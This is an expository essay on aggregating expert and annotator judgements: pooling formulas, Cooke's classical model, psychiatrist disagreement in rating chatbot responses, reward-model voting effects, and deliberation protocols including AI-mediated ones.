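A common shortcut is to average the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi call this a severe mistake. If one expert's 90 per cent range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, where neither expects the answer to be. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. The median of their combined distributions was quite close to 200.

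### What French's result rules out

O'Hagan reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that Simon French proposed two reasonable consistency criteria in 1985, and that no fixed rule for pooling experts' judgments can satisfy both.

One is external Bayesianity. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) explains that it requires the same result whether the facilitator combines the opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the child will recover as if the child won't. If both paediatricians update first, their probabilities become 0.964 and 0.75, and the linear pool gives 0.857. If the facilitator pools first and then updates, the linear pool gives 0.875. The logarithmic pool gives 0.90 either way.

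The other is marginalisation, which requires the same result whether the facilitator merges categories before or after pooling. Suppose the paediatricians had split recovery into two periods:

| | Within three months | Three to six months | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful paediatrician | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doubtful paediatrician | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Their probabilities of recovery within six months are still 0.9 and 0.5. But if the facilitator applies the logarithmic rule to all three categories and then adds the pooled probabilities of the first two, the answer is 0.68 instead of 0.75. The linear pool gives 0.70 in both cases.

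Genest (1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula that satisfies external Bayesianity. According to Dietrich, linear rules are similarly the only ones that satisfy marginalisation. A facilitator who insists on both criteria would therefore have to give one expert all the weight.

No formula can therefore be consistent in every respect, but some suit a particular analysis better than others. Expecting more data is a reason to choose the logarithmic pool, and planning to regroup the categories later is a reason to choose the linear one. The choice of formula is one of the decisions an analyst ought to record.

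### Opinions as evidence

French's result applies to fixed formulas, so a decision maker can avoid it by treating each expert's opinion as data. This approach is called Bayesian reconciliation. She starts with her own prior, judges how likely each expert would be to give the opinion he gave if the event were going to happen and how likely if it weren't, and then applies Bayes's rule.

Suppose everyone started at 0.5 and the two paediatricians then saw separate evidence. The one who says 0.9 has evidence favouring recovery by 9 to 1, and the one who says 0.5 has seen nothing that favours either outcome. Their combined evidence is still 9 to 1, so the combined probability is 0.9. If both had said 0.9, the combined odds would be 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 0.99, which no average could reach because an average cannot exceed the highest opinion in it. *Support for geometric pooling* cites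 a proof that when experts share a prior, a linear pool that gives every expert some weight cannot match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases.

But if both paediatricians had read the same study, odds of 81 to 1 would count that study twice, and the right probability would still be 0.9. The decision maker has to judge how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which she seldom knows.

The multiplication makes sense only because both experts are reporting on the same fact. Two people's mild preferences for A over B don't combine into one strong preference. But Bayesian reconciliation is useful to a developer who wants to estimate what a population prefers, because that is a fact and each annotator's answer is evidence about it.

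### Cooke's classical model

Specialists can also manipulate simple pooling formulas by exaggerating. The paediatrician who believes 0.9 can claim to be certain, which raises the linear pool from 0.70 to 0.75. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* proves that, outside trivial cases, people can do this under any rule that respects unanimous opinions and doesn't just follow one person. Annotators with strong feelings could similarly mark every preference as extreme.

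Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, discourages exaggeration by testing experts and weighting them by their results. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the steps:

1. The facilitator writes seed questions from the experts' own field. The best ones concern data that will appear soon after the elicitation, such as next month's official vaccination figures. The original advice was to use eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more.
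2. For each seed question and each real one, every expert gives a median and a range with a 5 per cent chance of a true value below it and a 5 per cent chance of one above it.
3. The facilitator gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well her stated probabilities match what happened.
4. The facilitator gives each expert an information score, which measures how specific her answers were.
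5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.
6. A linear pool with these weights combines the experts' distributions for the real questions.

If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below her range, 45 per cent between its lower end and her median, 45 per cent between her median and its upper end, and 5 per cent above it. With M seed questions, the facilitator compares the shares s that occurred with these expected shares p:

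mismatch = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p).

The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if her percentiles were right. The facilitator reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range:

information = Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the share of the range that each of her four intervals covers. For a percentage, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower answers 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. The table shows how this might work for three experts with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. The counts are the true values that fell below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it.

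| Expert | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
| Baker | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Clark | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Clark gives the most specific answers but is badly overconfident, so she gets no weight. Calibration dominates the product because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while information usually varies by only a small factor. In practice, the software tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pooled distribution scores best on the seed questions. This can leave a single expert with all the weight.

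Ten questions are a weak test of statistical accuracy, and Baker passed even though her "90 per cent" ranges missed the truth four times out of ten. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into moderate differences in score. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges, but the one who gets four medians exactly right scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Very low scores are more informative, and they are common: of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 per cent scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

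### Performance weights against equal weights

The obvious alternative to performance weighting is to give every expert the same weight. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the two approaches on those 33 studies. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of a study's seed questions, scored the pooled distributions on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies. Cooke and two other colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about twice in ten million tries.

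Performance weights outperform equal weights because they give more specific answers. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50, so both were well calibrated. But in the 33 studies, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights when at least half the seed questions were used to set the weights. Doubling that score roughly halves the width of a 90 per cent range.

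Performance weights also improve single best estimates, though by less. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts how uncertain they are and combining their distributions properly. The typical error with equal weights was only about 13 per cent larger than with performance weights.

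Cooke invented the method and helped to write both comparisons. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they increased the number to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests were unfair to performance weights because they held out one question at a time. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the pool that is then tested on that question.

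Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others or just got lucky. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that performance varied far less among the members of the shuffled panels than among those of the real ones. Some experts do seem to be more skilled at these questions.

O'Hagan objects that these studies use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions, not on the quantities the client wanted to know. Hanea and Nane advise facilitators to ask seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The evidence is therefore good for questions that closely resemble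 the seed questions, and weaker for questions that resemble them less.

### Substitutes for seed questions

A seed question works because the facilitator knows the answer and the expert doesn't. No question about values meets both conditions, but a developer could weight annotators by their accuracy on factual questions, their consistency, their agreement with "gold" labels or their predictions of what others will say.

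A developer can test annotators with checkable questions, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a drug. The scores justify giving high scorers more weight on similar factual questions, but they are little help in deciding whose opinion should count on how frank to be with a dying patient. Weighting by these scores can also change the verdict on values without anyone noticing. Suppose half the annotators pass a factual test, and 70 per cent of those who pass prefer A to B, compared with 40 per cent of those who fail. Overall, 55 per cent prefer A, but counting only those who pass raises the figure to 70. Using the higher figure is right if those who failed chose B because of a factual mistake, and wrong if they chose it because they care about different things.

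Someone who gives the same answer twice may have a settled view or be following a crude rule. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score for repeat consistency.

**Gold labels.** Many annotation projects include items the requester has already labelled, and drop annotators who disagree with those labels too often. Suppose 40 of every 100 annotators share the requester's outlook and match the gold labels 90 per cent of the time, while the other 60 match them half the time. If annotators must match at least eight of ten gold labels to stay, about 37 of the 40 will pass, but only about 3 of the 60. People who share the requester's outlook will then make up 92 per cent of the pool. That suits a project where annotators apply the developer's own standards, but if they are meant to represent the public, their labels will mostly reflect the requester's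 view instead.

A developer can ask annotators to predict what share of patients would prefer response A, then survey patients to find out. This works as a seed question because it has a true value that annotators don't know, so Cooke's scoring would apply unchanged. The scores would identify people who understand a community, which is useful for learning what that community thinks, but not people whose own values deserve more weight. A nurse may correctly predict that 80 per cent of patients will prefer a falsely reassuring answer and still think they shouldn't be given it. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, weighting annotators by the accuracy of these predictions will also favour those with typical views.

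None of these substitutes justifies giving one person's values more weight than another's. Where annotators have the authority to decide, equal weights are the natural default.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The weights would hardly matter if specialists with the same training agreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested for such agreement among three certified psychiatrists. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each respond to every message. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then separately rated all 360 responses on eight five-point scales, without knowing which system had written which response.

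The researchers measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses. By the usual standard, anything below 0.40 is poor. The eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295:

| Scale | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
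| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the 0.60 that counts as good.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Ratings of responses that might support suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022). However, their figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602. The general pattern holds, since the four kinds of response with the most disagreement all concerned suicide, self-harm or psychosis.

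The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour and found three different outlooks. Expert A put safety first and passed most responses that wouldn't hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive them away. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system can't see.

These outlooks fit the ratings best on the boundaries scale. Expert C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that an AI system, not a professional, was responding. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. Averaging the two ratings gives those 163 responses a 3, which matches neither expert's standard.

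Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion or a better rating guide would not remove the disagreement. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair for a panel of three. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't separate the outlook from that person's habits. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so some of the disagreement could come from day-to-day variation in a psychiatrist's ratings. The interviews also came after the ratings, and Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made. Expert C's account of the boundaries scale is more convincing than most after-the-fact explanations, because it predicts an unusual pattern that does appear in the ratings.

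The claim that Expert C was strict throughout is less certain. C gave the highest scores of the three experts on both harm scales, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as seeing more danger. But they describe those scales in one place as running from worst to best and in another as running from less harm to more. If the top score, 5, meant "best", C saw the least danger.

Much of the measured disagreement is also about strictness rather than which responses are better. On the boundaries scale, Expert A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Such a gap lowers the reliability figures even if both psychiatrists would rank the responses in the same order. Comparisons between responses would cancel it out, so comparison data for training a reward model might contain less conflict than these figures indicate. The difference in strictness matters a great deal for a safety filter, which has to decide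 whether a response is acceptable at all.

### Ten physicians with a reference answer

Doctors agree much better on some tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI systems' answers to medical exam questions were correct. On the 200 questions that all ten judged, the average agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.612, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had no joint practice session or discussion.

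The physicians could see the official answer on the screen, which gave them a shared standard and probably also anchored them. When they rated each question's difficulty, which had no official answer, their agreement fell to 0.208. The two figures come from different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the physicians had the same training in both tasks, which suggests that they agreed on correctness largely because they had an answer to check against. A developer shouldn't assume that specialists who agree on facts will also agree on what makes a good response.

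### What one reward model does with a conflict

Comparisons cancel out differences in strictness, but not differences in ranking. Suppose 55 per cent of specialists rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model:

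| Pair | Specialists | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gives the highest reward to B, although most specialists prefer A. One reward per response can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit matches each response's average win rate, which is 55 per cent for A, 72.5 per cent for B and 22.5 per cent for C. Ranking options by average pairwise wins gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

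The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Nobody ranks C first, but without it the model would have learned that A is better than B, instead of the reverse.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count when hidden context varies. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's outlook or the instructions she received. A developer who fits a single reward model to the three psychiatrists' comparisons has therefore adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

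Borda isn't necessarily a bad rule. Every specialist ranks B first or second, and 45 per cent rank A last. If A would be dangerous for some users, B may be the wiser choice. Borda is harder to defend when the developer has told everyone that the majority decides.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much this matters. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the average benefit a training method delivers with the best any system could deliver. They found that RLHF can fall short by an unlimited factor in the worst case, depending on how the developer selects the pairs. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does as well in the worst case as any method can. It looks for a system whose responses would win at least half their comparisons against any rival system's, and in the example it would always choose A. In *Theoretical Tensions in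 RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF does follow the majority under assumptions they consider realistic. Worst-case results don't show how often RLHF fails in practice, but the developer can look for such reversals directly by counting the pairs where the fitted model favours one response and most annotators chose the other.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can keep the range of specialists' answers instead of choosing a better formula to reduce them to a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional rewards, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Suppose three specialists rate one response 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, but a distributional model also records that the first is controversial. The developer can then favour responses whose lowest likely score is still acceptable. In Siththaranjan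 and colleagues' experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

The drawback is that the predicted spread doesn't show why annotators disagree. Without knowing who made each comparison, we often can't even tell from the comparisons whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold opposite preferences. This is another reason to have the same people judge related pairs.

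Separate reward models for each outlook preserve more. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking specialists to state their clinical outlook before they start, then keeping each set of ratings under its own label. Using separate models probably reduces statistical precision only modestly, as it does when each wording has its own model. Deciding which model to use is harder. A crisis hotline can choose the outlook that suits its callers, but nobody can tell in advance whether a general chatbot's next user will be idly curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues regard switching between outlooks during a conversation as an unsolved problem.

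A system can also abstain when specialists disagree, by giving a more cautious response or passing the case to a person. Jafari and colleagues favour this for suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Abstaining makes sense when a qualified person can take over, but otherwise giving the cautious response means siding with the more cautious specialists. A chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with a hotline number may satisfy Expert A, but its reply could be the cold, generic kind that Expert B thought would make people close the chat.

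Abstention also depends on detecting disagreement or doubt, and AI judges are poor at reporting theirs. In the German study, physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and they declined more often on harder questions. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained in about 0.5 per cent of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never abstained. A developer who replaces specialists with AI judges would lose most of these warnings.

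## Combining specialists through discussion

In behavioural aggregation, experts compare their reasons and settle on a group judgement. They can learn from one another, which combining their answers with a formula doesn't allow. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* calls this sharing of knowledge the main benefit of the approach. Discussion also lets a forceful expert sway a quiet one, so protocols differ in how much of it they allow.

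### SHELF, Delphi and IDEA

SHELF brings four to eight experts together, preferably in one room:

1. They agree on an exact definition of the quantity.
2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles.
3. The facilitator reveals everyone's figures, and the experts explain their reasons, citing the evidence dossier where they can.
4. The group agrees on a new set of judgements.
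5. The facilitator fits a curve to these, and the experts accept it or revise their answers.

Delphi keeps the experts apart. Each answers alone and gives reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their answers. The classic version repeats this until the answers converge, but there is no agreed definition of convergence. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report thresholds from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the experts' final distributions.

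IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend 10 to 20 experts, who can be split across several smaller sessions. Each expert privately gives a range, a best guess and a level of confidence. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates, without names, and asks why they differ. The experts then answer again in private. IDEA normally combines these second answers by averaging the experts' percentiles, which Cooke and colleagues consider a severe mistake. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence mixed and offer the linear pool as an alternative.

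| | SHELF | Probabilistic Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets | Everyone, usually in person | Nobody | Everyone or smaller groups, often by video or email |
| What is anonymous | The written record of who said what | All answers and reasons | The estimates in both rounds |
| Rounds | One private, one as a group | Two or more, all private | Two private, with a discussion between them |
| Final distribution | The group agrees on it | A formula produces it | A formula produces it |

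Participants in IDEA don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, explains that seeking consensus could let peer pressure distort people's judgements.

### The Horizon 2035 workshop

O'Hagan's 2014 workshop on long-term health conditions was part of Horizon 2035, a project to advise the British government on future demand for health services. His five experts were a statistician, a director of public health, a health service official, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. The team broke the number of conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, into parts:

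number in 2035 = (rate per person in 2012) × (1 + X/100) × (population aged 85 and over in 2035).

Good data existed for the rate in 2012 and for the future population, so the experts only had to judge X, the percentage change in the rate.

Their private judgements differed widely, but the discussion ended fairly quickly. O'Hagan then picked three values of X and asked the group for the probability of a result above or below each one. SHELF forbids this in the private round to prevent anchoring, but by the group stage the experts have heard so many numbers that three more should do little harm. Asking for probabilities also discourages them from haggling over a compromise between their medians. Facilitators avoid values where the answer is likely to be 50 per cent, because that answer is easy to give without thinking.

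No standard curve could match all three probabilities exactly. The group rejected a Student t distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, because their judgements were lopsided. They accepted a log-normal curve that started at −2 instead of zero. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve ruled out any fall of more than 2 per cent, but the experts thought such a fall unlikely enough to ignore. Ruling it out would matter if someone later used the curve as a prior, because under Bayes's rule no data can raise a probability of zero.

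The group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4 per cent. Only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. Even if that expert had said zero, the five private probabilities would have averaged at least 0.2, so the group's figure was no higher than the lowest possible equal-weight average. Good arguments could explain this, but so could social pressure. O'Hagan says that the experts faced a question about the figure and had reasons for keeping it. But the record contains neither the question nor the reasons, and he admits that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the judgements are defensible.

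### The rational impartial observer

In SHELF, the five experts try to agree on what a rational impartial observer might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing their discussion. They don't have to end up believing the same thing themselves. Suppose that, after an hour's talk, one paediatrician still gives a child a 0.9 chance of recovery and the other still says 0.5. They might agree that an observer would say 0.8, because the more hopeful one has treated far more children with this illness, while both keep their own estimates.

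In theory, SHELF's final distribution also represents what the imaginary observer would believe, whereas a distribution from a pooling formula represents nobody's belief. O'Hagan, who advises inviting people who listen to others, reports that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on the observer's view. This shows that imagining an observer produces agreement, but not that the resulting distribution is accurate.

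Values are harder to combine than factual judgements. Of the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses, one put safety first and another worried that a safe but cold reply would drive users away. Part of their dispute is factual. An observer could weigh the evidence on how many people leave after a cold reply, and both psychiatrists might accept an estimate of 10 per cent. They could still disagree about whether a lower risk of harmful advice justifies losing those users. The observer can't settle that disagreement by being rational, and being impartial only rules out favouring a psychiatrist because of her rank or her friends.

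Two impartial observers could even reach opposite conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that researchers have tried for choosing a statement on behalf of a group. One gives everybody's preferences equal weight, and the other considers only the person who likes the statement least. Suppose five people score one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all give another statement a 5. The first rule favours the first statement, which averages 5.8 rather than 5, while the second rule favours the other, whose lowest score is 5 rather than 1. Both rules treat all five people alike, so an observer would need a further value judgement to choose between them.

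A facilitator could instead ask what share of psychiatrists would accept this reply after hearing both sides. That question has an answer, which a second panel could check. The experts could agree on the observer's estimate without agreeing about the reply. But if the estimate is 60 per cent, somebody with authority still has to decide whether that is enough. The device therefore works for the factual parts of a dispute about values, and it can help the experts see which parts are left.

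### Deference, dominance and groupthink

Discussion has risks that formulas avoid. Junior experts may defer to senior ones. A strong personality or a few like-minded people may dominate while the group overlooks someone quieter. Groupthink, the tendency to stick to ideas that everyone will find acceptable, can leave a group overconfident.

SHELF's safeguards start with the choice of whom to invite. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member of the panel. An eminent expert with immovable opinions can send them in writing. During the meeting, the facilitator draws out the quieter people and stops the others from repeating themselves. O'Hagan warns in his checklist that "Two people giving the same argument doesn't make it twice as valid." On the package's web page, *SHELF*, he says that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should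 manage a competent elicitation, but in his 2019 article he treats the facilitator's expertise as no less important than the experts'.

The facilitator can also use the private judgements to check for groupthink. Suppose two paediatricians expect recovery to take 15 and 25 days, each with a standard deviation of 4 days. A linear pool of their beliefs has a standard deviation of 6.4 days, because it includes their disagreement. If they agree after discussion on 20 days with a standard deviation of 4, the facilitator should ask what they learned that resolved their disagreement. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods can produce distributions that are too narrow, and consider these methods less suitable for deciding whether to pay for more research.

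Delphi's anonymity protects panel members from social pressure, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the summaries. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) points out that the summary writer's framing affects how the panel sees each view. It also cites studies in which more than 90 per cent of participants dropped out between rounds.

### Starfish on the Great Barrier Reef

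Few studies have compared the estimates from a whole discussion protocol with the true values. One is *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, randomly divided them into eight groups, and asked them for 14 forecasts, such as the sea temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef. The groups discussed their first answers by email for ten days, and 58 people stayed for the second round. Over the next six months, the true values became available for all but one quantity, whose collection method had changed.

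In the first round, before any discussion, most groups' averages were at least as accurate as the median individual, with a typical error of 0.032 against 0.042 on the researchers' scale. The lower error therefore came from averaging rather than discussion. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, which suggests that deferring to the most senior person would have been a poor strategy.

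Hemming and colleagues report that discussion and revision improved the judgements further. Some corrections were basic. One participant replaced an estimate of 60 starfish per survey tow with 0.6. Another, who had thought the reef was in a different place, lowered their best guess to 4, which was still nearly thirty times the true figure of 0.14. Every group had a discussion, so we can't tell from the study how much people would have improved just by answering twice.

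No experiment has yet shown which protocol is best, as O'Hagan pointed out and Jiang and colleagues repeat in November 2026 for fields where data are scarce. But the reef study had most of what a proper trial needs: dozens of participants, random groups and answers that arrived within months. A larger version could assign some groups to SHELF and others to Delphi.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can take over the facilitator's work of finding common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

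1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, given that person's opinion, and a simulated ranked-choice election picked the leading ones.
4. The participants ranked these and wrote private critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafted new statements in light of the critiques. The participants ranked those too, then chose between the old winner and the new one.

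Each question took about 15 minutes. The participants never spoke to one another, so the procedure is closer to Delphi than to a SHELF workshop.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they received no critiques. The AI statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

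Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but those people had no conversation either, so the result doesn't show that the system works better than a conversation. Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

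The system's statements reflected minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, which had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion showed some sign of shifting in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system assumes participants are already informed.

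Critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several replies. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

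Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, suggesting that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing all of its views. That is plausible, but an endorsement score doesn't show whether the account is fair or just vague. Five people might endorse "Chatbots should be honest but kind" and still disagree about every reply to a beginner's poem.

### AI models as panel members

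*Scalable Delphi* replaces the experts too. Five copies of a language model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another acts as mediator. *Scalable Delphi* first tests these panels on known quantities, the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. These panels answered only once, so their accuracy doesn't show whether discussion helps.

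The models were also fairly close to human experts on some questions with no known answer. Two human panels' estimates of how far AI would help people write malware differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5.0 points. However, both models' median estimates of how much ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

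Agreement among five personas running on the same model gives a developer weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts, because the personas mostly repeat one model's opinion. In a study of ransomware, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after mediation. When the same persona ran on different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after mediation.

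AI panels may be more useful for testing questions than for answering them. The ransomware briefing said that 30 per cent of victims paid and that those who paid gave $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five AI panellists on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. Rerunning a panel of people would have taken far longer, since a three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months.

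Speed and Metwally keep human experts on the panel and have Gemini 2.5 Pro gather and summarise the evidence. Gemini reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions in six published consensus documents. Speed and Metwally told it to use only earlier sources, but the documents may have been in its training data. Its answers also matched the general direction of six clinicians' views on 19 of 20 items about insomnia.

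They then asked panels of six senior experts to rate 143 statements about endurance running and 159 about strength training. The panels reached some form of consensus on more than 90 per cent. One category was "conditional consensus", where the ratings differed but the experts' reasons named the conditions under which each rating applied. This category would be useful in annotation, because two specialists who rate a reply differently may be imagining different users. But the same facilitator prepared the AI's sources and decided which of the experts' reasons were compatible, so a second person should repeat the sorting. The experts also answered only once, so they never revised their ratings, which is the defining step of the Delphi method.

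One test of whether such a system measures human judgement is whether its result would change if the people involved changed their minds. The Habermas Machine passes because its participants write the opinions and cast the final votes. But its simulated election discards most of the drafts before anyone sees them, so the developer should show people a random sample of the rejected drafts to check the predictions. The hybrid panels also pass, although Gemini's summaries could anchor the experts. *Scalable Delphi* fails because it consults nobody after someone writes the briefing. This may be acceptable for estimating a risk, which can be partly checked against known quantities, but for values the result would reflect only the model's training. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because mediators like the Habermas Machine still require participants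 to read, write and return. Such a representative would pass only if it kept up with the views of the person it represents.

### What discussion would add to annotation

If the three psychiatrists had discussed some of the 360 responses they rated, they would probably have discovered within minutes how differently they read the boundaries scale. They could then have agreed on what the scale meant, as SHELF requires before anyone judges a quantity. That agreement would not have settled how much warmth to give up for safety.

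IDEA suits this work better than SHELF because it doesn't require the specialists to agree at the end. They would rate a response privately, see each other's ratings and reasons without names, discuss them, and rate the response again privately. The developer should keep both sets of ratings. If the ratings move closer together because someone realized they had misread the response or learned a relevant fact, the second set is probably better. If the ratings moved and nobody can say why, the specialists may have deferred to one another. To measure what the discussion adds, the developer could choose half of the disputed responses at random and have the specialists rate those again without discussing them.

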